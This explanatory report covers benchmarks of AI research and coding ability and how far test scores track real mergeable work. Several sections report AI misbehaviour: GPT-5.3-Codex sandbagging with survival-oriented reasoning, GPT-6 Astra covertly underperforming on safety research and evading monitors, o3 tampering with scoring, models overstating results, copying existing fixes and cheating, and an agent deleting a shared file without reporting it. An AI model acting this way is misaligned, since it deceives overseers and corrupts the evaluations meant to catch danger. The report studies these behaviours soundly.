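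Under the new framework of April 2025, OpenAI placed o3 below High because it did poorly on open-ended work. On PaperBench, for instance, o3 scored 18%, behind o1 at 23%. OpenAI's judgment seems reasonable, since a model that reproduces 44% of selected code changes but does worse than its predecessor at replicating research isn't obviously close to being a good research engineer.

Later cards used more definite wording. In August OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 "did not meet our High thresholds". In December, *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) concluded that the test results ruled out High for GPT-5.2-Codex. Neither card gives the pull-request score that would have counted as High, so outsiders can't tell how far below it the models were.

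In February 2026, OpenAI again ruled out High for GPT-5.3-Codex, but its case looks weaker in hindsight. This time it listed only two tests, Monorepo-Bench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A, and no model had scored far into double figures on the second. Five months later it retired both, saying that the first was nearly saturated and the second partly unsolvable. A test near its maximum can't show how much better a model has become, and low scores on a partly impossible test are poor evidence that a model lacks ability. OpenAI may well have been right, and it presumably also knew how the model performed in daily use, but the evidence it published was thin for such a strong claim.

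### Slower gains after o3

The first sign of a slowdown came in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which combined deep research's abilities with a command line and a web browser it could operate. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model showed no improvement on software engineering and AI research tasks relevant to self-improvement. That isn't very surprising, since the model belonged to the o3 family and its main new abilities were in other areas.

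OpenAI reported "modest improvement" for GPT-5 across all its self-improvement evaluations. GPT-5 scored higher than any earlier model on the pull requests, but OpenAI showed the size of the gain only in a chart. Some of the gain could have come from a change of settings, because OpenAI ran its safety tests with GPT-5 producing longer output than outside developers could request, and it warned that this setting can change scores.

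METR's estimates for the same two models suggest steadier progress, with the time horizon rising from about an hour and a half for o3 to two and a quarter hours for GPT-5. The range for GPT-5 was wide, from 65 minutes to four and a half hours, but the central estimate was in line with the long-term trend. A model's time horizon can therefore grow by half without a large change in its pull-request score. This would happen if, for example, most of OpenAI's tasks were much shorter or much longer than two hours.

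In December, GPT-5.2-Codex tied with GPT-5.2 Thinking. The models are closely related, so a similar score was likely. But OpenAI had adapted GPT-5.2-Codex for long coding jobs, including large reorganizations of existing code, and it still scored no higher on a test of changes to a real codebase. Either the extra training didn't help with this kind of task or the test was no longer good at detecting improvement.

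Scores on Monorepo-Bench followed a similar pattern in 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex scored close to both GPT-5.2 models. OpenAI described the scores of GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 as "slightly higher" than those of the models they were compared with. The three releases came within about three months, so small differences between them don't necessarily mean slow progress over a year. Two slight gains in a row might add up to several points.

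### Had the models stalled, or had the test?

Given why OpenAI dropped Monorepo-Bench, the flat scores are probably due mainly to a ceiling in the test, which can hide a good deal of progress. Suppose 30% of the tasks are impossible to pass from the prompt alone, because their hidden tests check for an arbitrary name like `data_position`. The highest possible score is then 70%. A model that improves from 60% to 65% has halved its avoidable failures, from 10% of the tasks to 5%, but looks only slightly better on a chart.

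Results on other long computer tasks also make it unlikely that the models had stopped improving. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.2-Codex completed 53% of the scenarios at least once in 16 tries, GPT-5.3-Codex 80%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 73% and GPT-5.5 93%. On a harder set of 11 attack scenarios from the security company Irregular, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none, GPT-5.4 Thinking five and GPT-5.5 seven. These tests measure hacking, but research engineering also involves reading unfamiliar systems, running commands and recovering from mistakes. On MLE-bench, which is closer to AI research, GPT-5.4 Thinking did significantly better than the models OpenAI compared it with.

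Some of the slowdown may still be real. On OpenAI's test of debugging its own research experiments, GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%, not significantly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking. A score near 50% leaves more obvious room for improvement, unless many of those tasks are flawed as well. Models may have been improving faster at work with a clear goal, such as breaking into a server, than at finding their way around one company's code and research. But GPT-5.5 was released only about a month after GPT-5.4 Thinking, so comparing the two gives only weak evidence of a slowdown.

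A model may also have scored low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would be a serious problem for a test meant to warn of dangerous ability. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on question-and-answer tests in subjects like biology and chemistry. In some cases the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release.

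There is no evidence that this happened on Monorepo-Bench, and it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Apollo found no sandbagging in its tests of GPT-5.5, which still scored only slightly higher than the comparison models. That finding isn't conclusive, because in about half of the relevant attempts on one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 showed signs of recognizing that its alignment was being tested. OpenAI has since begun to report on a related behavior, "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

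The plateau on the original test is harder to explain. OpenAI never called that test saturated, and o3, at 44%, still failed more than half the tasks. But without a human baseline or a count of faulty tasks, people outside the company can't tell whether the highest achievable score was 100%, 80% or 60%. GPT-5's small gain could mean that it was only slightly better than o3 at this work, or that most of the remaining tasks were very hard or impossible.

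### Why the two series can't be joined

The scores from o1's 12% through o3's 44% to GPT-5.5's can't reliably be read as one trend, because they come from two different tests. GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex have results on both tests, but they scored the same on the original one, so they provide only one point for comparing the two scales.

One point of comparison isn't enough to convert scores between the two tests. Suppose both models scored 50% on the original test and 60% on Monorepo-Bench. Scores would then be ten points higher on the new test at that level of ability, but a five-point gain on the new test might correspond to two points on the old one, or to ten. OpenAI would have to run a much weaker or stronger model on both tests to find out which. o3 would be a good choice, since its score of 44% is one of the few exact figures available. Even then, the relationship would change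 near the top if either test had a ceiling.

The pull-request scores also stop before any model reached High for self-improvement, the level they were meant to warn about. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models was High. GPT-6.2 Astra reached that level in November, four months after OpenAI retired Monorepo-Bench. No published pass rate therefore corresponds to High, so the earlier scores don't show how close o3 or GPT-5.5 came to it.

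## Tests closer to research itself

The system card that reported o3's 44% on past pull requests also includes easier and harder tests. o3 and o4-mini correctly answered nearly all the coding questions from OpenAI's interview for research engineers, and OpenAI concluded that the questions had probably become too easy to be useful. On PaperBench, where a model tries to reproduce a published AI paper, o3 scored 18% and o4-mini 24%.

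The scores fall as the work gets longer and less tightly specified, from an hour-long puzzle to a change in a large codebase to a whole research project. But the tests use different scales, and PaperBench isn't simply a harder version of the pull-request test, since o4-mini did worse than o3 on the pull requests but better on PaperBench.

### Reproducing a published paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers that a leading machine-learning conference singled out in 2024. For each one, the model has to understand the paper's contribution, write all the code from scratch and run the experiments. Each paper's original authors helped write a rubric that divides the job into a tree of smaller and smaller requirements. A second language model grades each of the smallest requirements as met or unmet, and the marks combine into a weighted average at every branch. *What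 Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for instance, used o3-mini as the grader.

Suppose a rubric has three main branches: writing the code (weight 2), getting the experiments to run (weight 1) and obtaining results that match the paper's (weight 3). A model writes all the code correctly, gets half the experiments to run and matches none of the results. It scores

(2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) / 6 ≈ 42%

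A model could score 18% from partial credit without reproducing a single paper. The pull-request test is all-or-nothing, so the same work would earn zero there. o3's 18% is therefore weaker than it looks beside the 44%.

The best agent in the original study, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. Starace and colleagues also had people with strong machine-learning PhD backgrounds attempt some of the papers, and the models did not beat them. A cheaper variant of the test, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades the code without running it, so its scores don't show whether the experiments work. OpenAI later used a subset of ten papers, and in December 2025 GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher on it than any earlier OpenAI model.

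Even the full version gives the model a paper that explains which idea to try, how to measure it and what result to expect. A model that scored 100% would be an excellent research engineer, but the test wouldn't show whether it could come up with ideas worth testing.

### Competing for medals

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives the model a goal and leaves the method open. Its 75 competitions come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. In one, the model has to identify chemicals from rotated pictures of molecules. The model usually gets 24 hours to prepare the data, train its own models and submit a file of predictions. The testers score the file against hidden answers and see where it would have placed on the human leaderboard. A bronze medal or better counts as a success.

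When the benchmark came out, the best system was o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, which won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. A year later, *The FM Agent* (2025) reported medals in 43.6%, including gold in 22.7%. *EurekAgent* (2026) then reported 85.7%, but that was six medals in only seven competitions, all from the benchmark's "Lite" section and each attempted once. One more failure would have lowered the figure to 71%.

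Comparing models with the human leaderboard makes their scores easy to interpret, but it favors newer models, which can use techniques published after the human entrants' competition closed. Discussions of old competitions may also be in a model's training data, a kind of contamination that Chan and colleagues examined in the original paper.

By 2026 OpenAI had replaced many of the old competitions with ones from 2025 and 2026. The revised version has 72 problems, and it ranks each solution against strong solutions that models produced with extra computing power, instead of against people's. OpenAI considers this version more informative than the original, though closer to saturation. A high score now means that a model did well compared with other AI systems, and it's no longer obvious how the model compares with human data scientists.

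### Problems that held up OpenAI's own projects

OpenAI-Proof Q&A, the set of 20 problems that had each delayed a major project, was the hardest of OpenAI's internal tests by score. A problem might involve strange measurements in a training run or a system that had slowed down for no apparent reason. The model got the old code, logs and experiment data, and had to explain the cause.

In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the three models compared, at 5.8%, or little more than one correct diagnosis per run of 20 problems. The flaws that led OpenAI to retire the test can't fully explain such a low score. Even if half of the problems were impossible, the model would have solved fewer than one in eight of the rest.

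GPT-5.5's median on the debugging test was far higher, at 50.5%. Part of the reason must be that the problems were easier, since an individual researcher had solved some of them in a few hours. The standard for success may also be looser. When OpenAI broke the debugging results down by task length, it counted any help that would have unblocked the researcher, including a partial explanation. That standard suits an assistant better than a system that has to work alone, because nobody would be there to complete the explanation.

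Scores on the debugging test then rose quickly. GPT-6 Astra reached 78.05% in September 2026, or 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI still placed this below its "indicative threshold" for the High level, but did not say what the threshold was.

Debugging is one of five tests in the suite that replaced Monorepo-Bench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A.

| Test | Task | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find the causes of real bugs in OpenAI's experiments | Success at diagnosing or resolving the bugs |
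| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness, and speed against a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one chip | Share of the original training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a raw language model within five hours | Share of the gap to a finished version closed |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Enter recent data-science competitions | Rank among strong AI-generated solutions |

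Most of these tests fix the measure of success in advance and reward finding a better answer. On NanoGPT, the best human solution scores 72.38%, which means cutting a ten-minute training run to about two minutes and 46 seconds. OpenAI reports its models' results in charts and warns that success with a tiny model doesn't demonstrate an ability to plan and run training at the scale of a frontier lab. On PostTrainBench Lite, OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models often relied on a narrow set of strategies.

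The AI company Prime Intellect ran a similar contest that counts training steps. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps to reach the target, and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in almost nine days of work, closing 82% of the gap. It had closed about 41% after the first 24 hours. None of the models invented a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled ones already in the literature.

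### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind test for this

Anthropic's internal suite also consists mostly of optimization tasks, and the company translates its thresholds into hours of expert work. In one task, models must speed up a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors. Anthropic treats a fourfold speed-up as equivalent to four to eight hours of skilled work. Claude Opus 4 averaged about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic had already reported that Claude Opus 4.6 saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability, so they could no longer show that a model was safely below the company's threshold.

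Despite the 52-fold speed-up, Anthropic's staff, who used Mythos Preview in their daily work, did not think it was close to substituting for their research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. They also followed up several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real, but smaller or different in kind than people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

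Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering problems, which includes the kernel task where o3 tampered with the scoring. Each problem has a starting solution, worth 0, and an expert's reference solution, worth 1. In METR's original 2024 study, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. The experts made better use of extra time, and scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported an average score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the reference solution took 94. Google DeepMind still placed the model's overall performance below the company's alert threshold for AI research.

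METR's own time-horizon test has become less reliable at the upper end of its range. When METR discarded the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, several of the longest tasks had no data left. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR did not regard this as a robust measurement. It relied on other test scores and the general trend to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

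### Two questions that nobody had published answers to

Benchmarks like these need a number to maximize, which much of research doesn't have. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, got around this by using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave an agent each paper's central question and asked it to produce its own paper. Members of the original teams then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

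One question was how to describe and control the "personas" that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and separate credits for experiments. It could search the web and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but the engineering went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines without help, although people patched a fault in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts. The engineering was better than even people in the field had predicted. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

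The original authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and close to their own early approaches. But the agents ran small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, got weak results and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. In one run, the agent went from a few failed detectors to arguing that no such detector could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, noticed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

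The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and extra checks, but they never started over with a different approach, even though they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both human reviewers, Africa and Viet Nguyen, complained about the writing, and both papers ran over the conference's page limit.

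Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a better dataset but made most of the same mistakes. It also budgeted badly in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost nothing for the writing.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, had already answered the questions in their own way and had coauthored the study. Some of the study's core team also disclose that they are publicly skeptical that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The rejections still look sound because the faults were so basic, but these limitations make it hard to say how often agents would fail on other questions, particularly the more incremental ones that make up much of a lab's work.

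OpenAI has offered an example of that ordinary work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol, given a short prompt, found the training settings, chose the chips and ran the training script for Luna, another model in the family. That could save researchers a lot of time, but the script already existed.

### Inventing a method, and choosing the next experiment

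In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested invention more directly, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It took a recent training method that people had developed and checked whether models that hadn't seen it could devise something as good. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results aren't directly comparable.

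The most favorable result for AI came the same month from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). Jaffe and Sherburn had earlier helped build PaperBench and MLE-bench, which both mix judgment with coding. *TasteVal* separates judgment from coding. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs all the code. Human experts worked through the same coding model, so the test compared research choices rather than programming.

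There were eight private tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They then calculated how much sooner a model reached a given score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time

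If an expert needs the full 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for the experts, and most of the difference is the cost of human labor.

Among the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the final results, measured as the improvement over a simple baseline, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

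The two trends can differ because progress on a task usually slows down. Suppose an expert makes 99% of their total improvement in the first 20 hours and spends another 20 on the last 1%. A model that is slightly ahead of the expert at 20 hours has already matched the expert's final score, so its multiplier is 2. A small advantage in quality can therefore appear as a large advantage in time. The saving is still valuable to a lab that is short of chips, but a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean that the model's results were 2.3 times as good.

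Jaffe and Sherburn also checked how original the work was by having another model compare 540 of the AI systems' final submissions with the existing literature. Many adjusted a known recipe or combined known parts, and a few changed one of the parts substantially. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did the experts' submissions. A search through about 1,600 further experiments from the best AI runs found none either. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough for anybody to invent much, so TasteVal gives little evidence about whether people are better at inventing than AI systems.

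### Why the results point in different directions

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8, which had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, slightly below the expert standard. Opus 5.5 might have written a better paper. But the gap between 0.84 and 2.3 seems too small to explain why one study ended in two firm rejections while in the other the model beat the experts, especially since the interval for Opus 4.8 runs from 0.45 to 1.78.

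The difference in feedback probably matters more. In TasteVal, the model gets a reliable score after every experiment, usually within ten minutes of submitting a solution, so it can try something, see whether the score goes up and continue from there. The agents writing papers had only reviews, which pointed out problems but not how to fix them. They also had to decide what would count as an answer.

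Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so nobody knows how much hiding it would have hurt them. Still, a drop of about half is roughly what one would expect if much of the models' success came from following a clear signal. Even this version was far more clearly defined than the work behind a NeurIPS paper, because the task was still to get the best result on a hidden measure.

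Epoch AI's result suggests a different limit, because the models it tested did have something to optimize and still fell far short. The human method was presumably hard to reach by combining familiar techniques, which is what the TasteVal models mostly did. If so, the two October results are compatible, because a model can be quicker than an expert at combining known ideas well and still fail to find a new one. That conclusion rests on only one method, though, and the best human methods are an unusually high standard, since most researchers don't invent one in a typical month.

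In both of the longer studies, the AI agents relied on too little evidence. The strongest human entrants in TasteVal first measured how much their results varied from run to run, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study drew large conclusions from small tests. In TasteVal, the next score would often reveal such a mistake, but in an open-ended project it could send the work in the wrong direction for days.

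These results suggest that models could do much of the job for an engineer like Ines, whose fix for the repeated documents came with a clear test. They are less encouraging about the step before that, noticing that a strange result is worth investigating.

### When a model could do better but doesn't

These tests measure what a model can do only if it is trying. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did not try. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as work to make models more capable. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the tasks were presented as capabilities work and 10% when they were presented as safety research, and it did not disclose that its safety work was worse.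 The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thought that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. Because Astra instead underperformed without saying so, someone who had seen only the safety-framed results would have underestimated its ability by more than a third. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior, and in earlier tests where OpenAI deliberately pushed Astra to evade them, the model could underperform without being detected.

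Refusals and restrictions can also distort scores, though they are easier to spot. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn left it out of those models' averages instead of counting it as a failure. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities on frontier AI research. That might have contributed to the model's 2% score in Epoch AI's test, although Fable 5 had the best result in Prime Intellect's contest.

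OpenAI's debugging test includes six tasks in which a model has to find misbehavior in other models or faulty training environments. This is safety research, so Astra's reluctance could have lowered its score of 78%. If the six are among the 41 tasks, it could have lowered the score by at most 15 percentage points, even if Astra deliberately failed all six.

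## Would the passing code be merged?

A model may try hard and pass every test but still write code that no engineer would accept. In Ines's example, one attempt passed even though its code reread the training data from the beginning after each restart, a flaw that a colleague would probably have caught in review.

### What reviewers look for

Another attempt at the same task might pass all three hidden tests and restart quickly, but the colleague could still find plenty wrong with it. In this example, the model has renamed functions in files unrelated to restarts, which makes the change harder to check. It hasn't added a test, so the next person to edit the data code could bring the bug back without noticing. The team's guide to restarting a run still describes the old behavior. The model has also written its own function for saving files, although the codebase already has one, so the team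 now has to maintain both. Worst of all, it has changed the layout of the saved copies, and another team's program for scoring models can no longer read them.

The three hidden tests check none of this. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to build a benchmark that covers the rest. They work with Cognition, which sells a coding agent. They wrote 150 tasks with maintainers (the people who decide what a project accepts) from 36 open-source projects. For each task, the maintainer listed faults serious enough to stop a merge, called "blockers", and lesser faults that only lower the score. The benchmark also checks that the tests a model writes fail when run on the unrepaired code.

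One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users see the same text, but if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the warning will be split between two places. The maintainer had listed this as a problem that would block a merge.

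Opus 4.8 scored highest in June 2026, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. These scores are weighted, so they aren't the share of its patches that a project would merge. They also depend on the maintainers' taste, and a different maintainer might have accepted the split warning.

### METR's first comparison

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares tests with human review of the same work. METR took 18 issues that the maintainers of two large open-source projects had already resolved. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The maintainers had spent 20 minutes to four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues without seeing the tests that came with the human solutions.

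The agent passed those tests in 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 issues and judged that none could be merged without substantial further work, including the four that had passed the tests. One of those four didn't implement the main feature correctly, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had formatting problems, three had poor or missing documentation, and two had other faults, such as code that was hard to read or maintain.

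Most of these faults were easy to fix. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took. Starting from a passing attempt might therefore save a developer time, but the estimate is rough, and the people who made it were not the projects' maintainers.

Four passing attempts is also a tiny sample. Even if half of all passing attempts were mergeable, METR would have drawn four unmergeable ones about one time in sixteen. METR also warned that both projects have very high standards, that its scaffold was basic, and that it had picked issues with many good tests, which may be more clearly defined than most.

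### Asking the maintainers

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger study with better-qualified reviewers. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The main analysis counted patches that had failed the tests as rejected and used the maintainers' decisions for those that had passed.

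METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from an AI, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. It also included 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged every one of them years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. Some of the rejections must reflect differences in judgment, so METR used 68% as its baseline and divided the models' merge rates by it. For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

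Even after this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 35 points, and the merge rate was a third to a half of the pass rate. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and produced a patch that maintainers would accept on about 23%.

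The 68% baseline comes from 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's intervals don't include. If the true baseline were 55%, the adjusted merge rates would be nearly a quarter higher, but a gap of about 16 points would remain.

Some of the patches were rejected only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem, despite passing the tests. The move from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, while GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

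METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant approval by the maintainers. Both numbers are imprecise because few SWE-bench problems take long enough to estimate them well, but METR regards the large difference as robust. It is less sure whether the gap between passing and merging was growing. Merge rates rose more slowly than pass rates across the five models, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release.

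The maintainers were more lenient than METR's staff had been in August, when none of the four passing attempts was good enough to merge. The human patches were smaller this time, changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault in all four earlier attempts.

METR's main caveat is that the models had no chance to revise their code, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again. When Ines's colleague asked about the sixty-four machines, she fixed her code and merged it, but METR's study would have counted her first version as rejected. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing review, and it expects that better prompting would remove many of the quality problems.

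The reviews were also somewhat artificial. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on, and they may have recognized old issues that their projects had already fixed. METR used only one benchmark and one scaffold. The newest model it tested came out in September 2025, so the results may not hold for the models of late 2026. METR thought the gap might help explain why AI tools had slowed experienced developers down in a separate METR trial.

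### When tests reject good code

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if the 362 unaudited problems have no flaws.

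In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. Correct solutions that used another name failed, as the `loader_offset` attempt at Ines's task did. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For instance, one human pull request had fixed three bugs, but the model's instructions described only one.

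A model can pass tests like these by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a setting called `edit_only` that the problem description left out, and GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning which software version had introduced the setting. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. So besides lowering scores overall, the flawed tests favor models that saw the solutions in training.

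OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The best score had already reached 80%, so at least one model must have passed some of the broken tasks.

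Repairing such a benchmark takes a lot of work. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspect tasks. A task's instructions had to mention every behavior the hidden tests checked, but did not have to explain how the human solution achieved it. The team threw out 89 of 200 suspect tasks.

Tougher tests still reject some correct patches and pass some wrong ones. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) reviewed 90 patches for Django, a Python web framework, all of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. It judged eight of the 60 that had failed a tougher set of tests to be correct, and three of the 30 that had passed the tougher set to be wrong.

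These errors also matter for METR's maintainer study, which assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption on 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. But it hadn't chosen the patches at random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that valid patches may fail more often on the hardest issues. If maintainers would have accepted many of the failing patches, the gap between pass rate and merge rate is smaller than METR reported.

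### Passing without doing the task

In its August 2025 study, METR threw out several attempts because the agent had found the human solution on GitHub, the website where both projects keep their code. NIST, the US government's standards agency, describes agents on SWE-bench Verified that learned how a project's code had later changed. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that on 20 hard tasks in public codebases, nearly every model tested tried to find the existing fix instead of working it out. Such copying should be harder on OpenAI's private pull requests.

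A model can also write code that works for the tests it can see and little else. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents large programs to build along with some visible tests, then ran hidden tests that used several features together. Every model could pass essentially all the visible tests, but the hidden-test results fell further behind as the programs became more complex. Hiding the tests, as OpenAI does, is therefore an important safeguard, although a model could still guess what they check.

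Models vary widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan runs agents through 25 scenarios based on ordinary work and counts the runs in which they cheat. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of runs. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

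These rates can't simply be subtracted from a coding score, because Gray Swan's scenarios include misconduct unrelated to passing tests, and cheating doesn't always succeed. But with a model like Gemini 3.8 Flash, testers would have to read the attempts that passed before trusting any pass rate.

### How often open-source projects accept agents' work

Open-source projects decide every day whether to merge code written by agents. Many researchers study these decisions using AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), the dataset's curated part has 33,596 pull requests from projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's rough measure of popularity. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote nearly two-thirds of those pull requests.

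*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars, 61% of which had been merged. The rate differs greatly between agents. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports merge rates of 83% for Codex and 45% for Copilot, GitHub's own agent.

But *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which uses the same dataset, reports a rate of 68% for Copilot. It counts only closed pull requests that came from projects with certain licenses and had received a comment or review from someone other than the creator. This selection seems to account for most of the 23-point difference.

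The way people use each agent can affect its acceptance rate just as much. For example, suppose two tools each write 100 changes, 50 of them good. The first tool opens a pull request for every change, and the project merges the 50 good ones, so its acceptance rate is 50%. Users of the second tool review the changes first and discard 40 of the bad ones. The project then merges 50 out of 60, or 83%, although the two tools write equally good code. Copilot typically opens the pull request itself after a maintainer assigns it an issue, so its users may screen its changes less than people who work alongside an agent.

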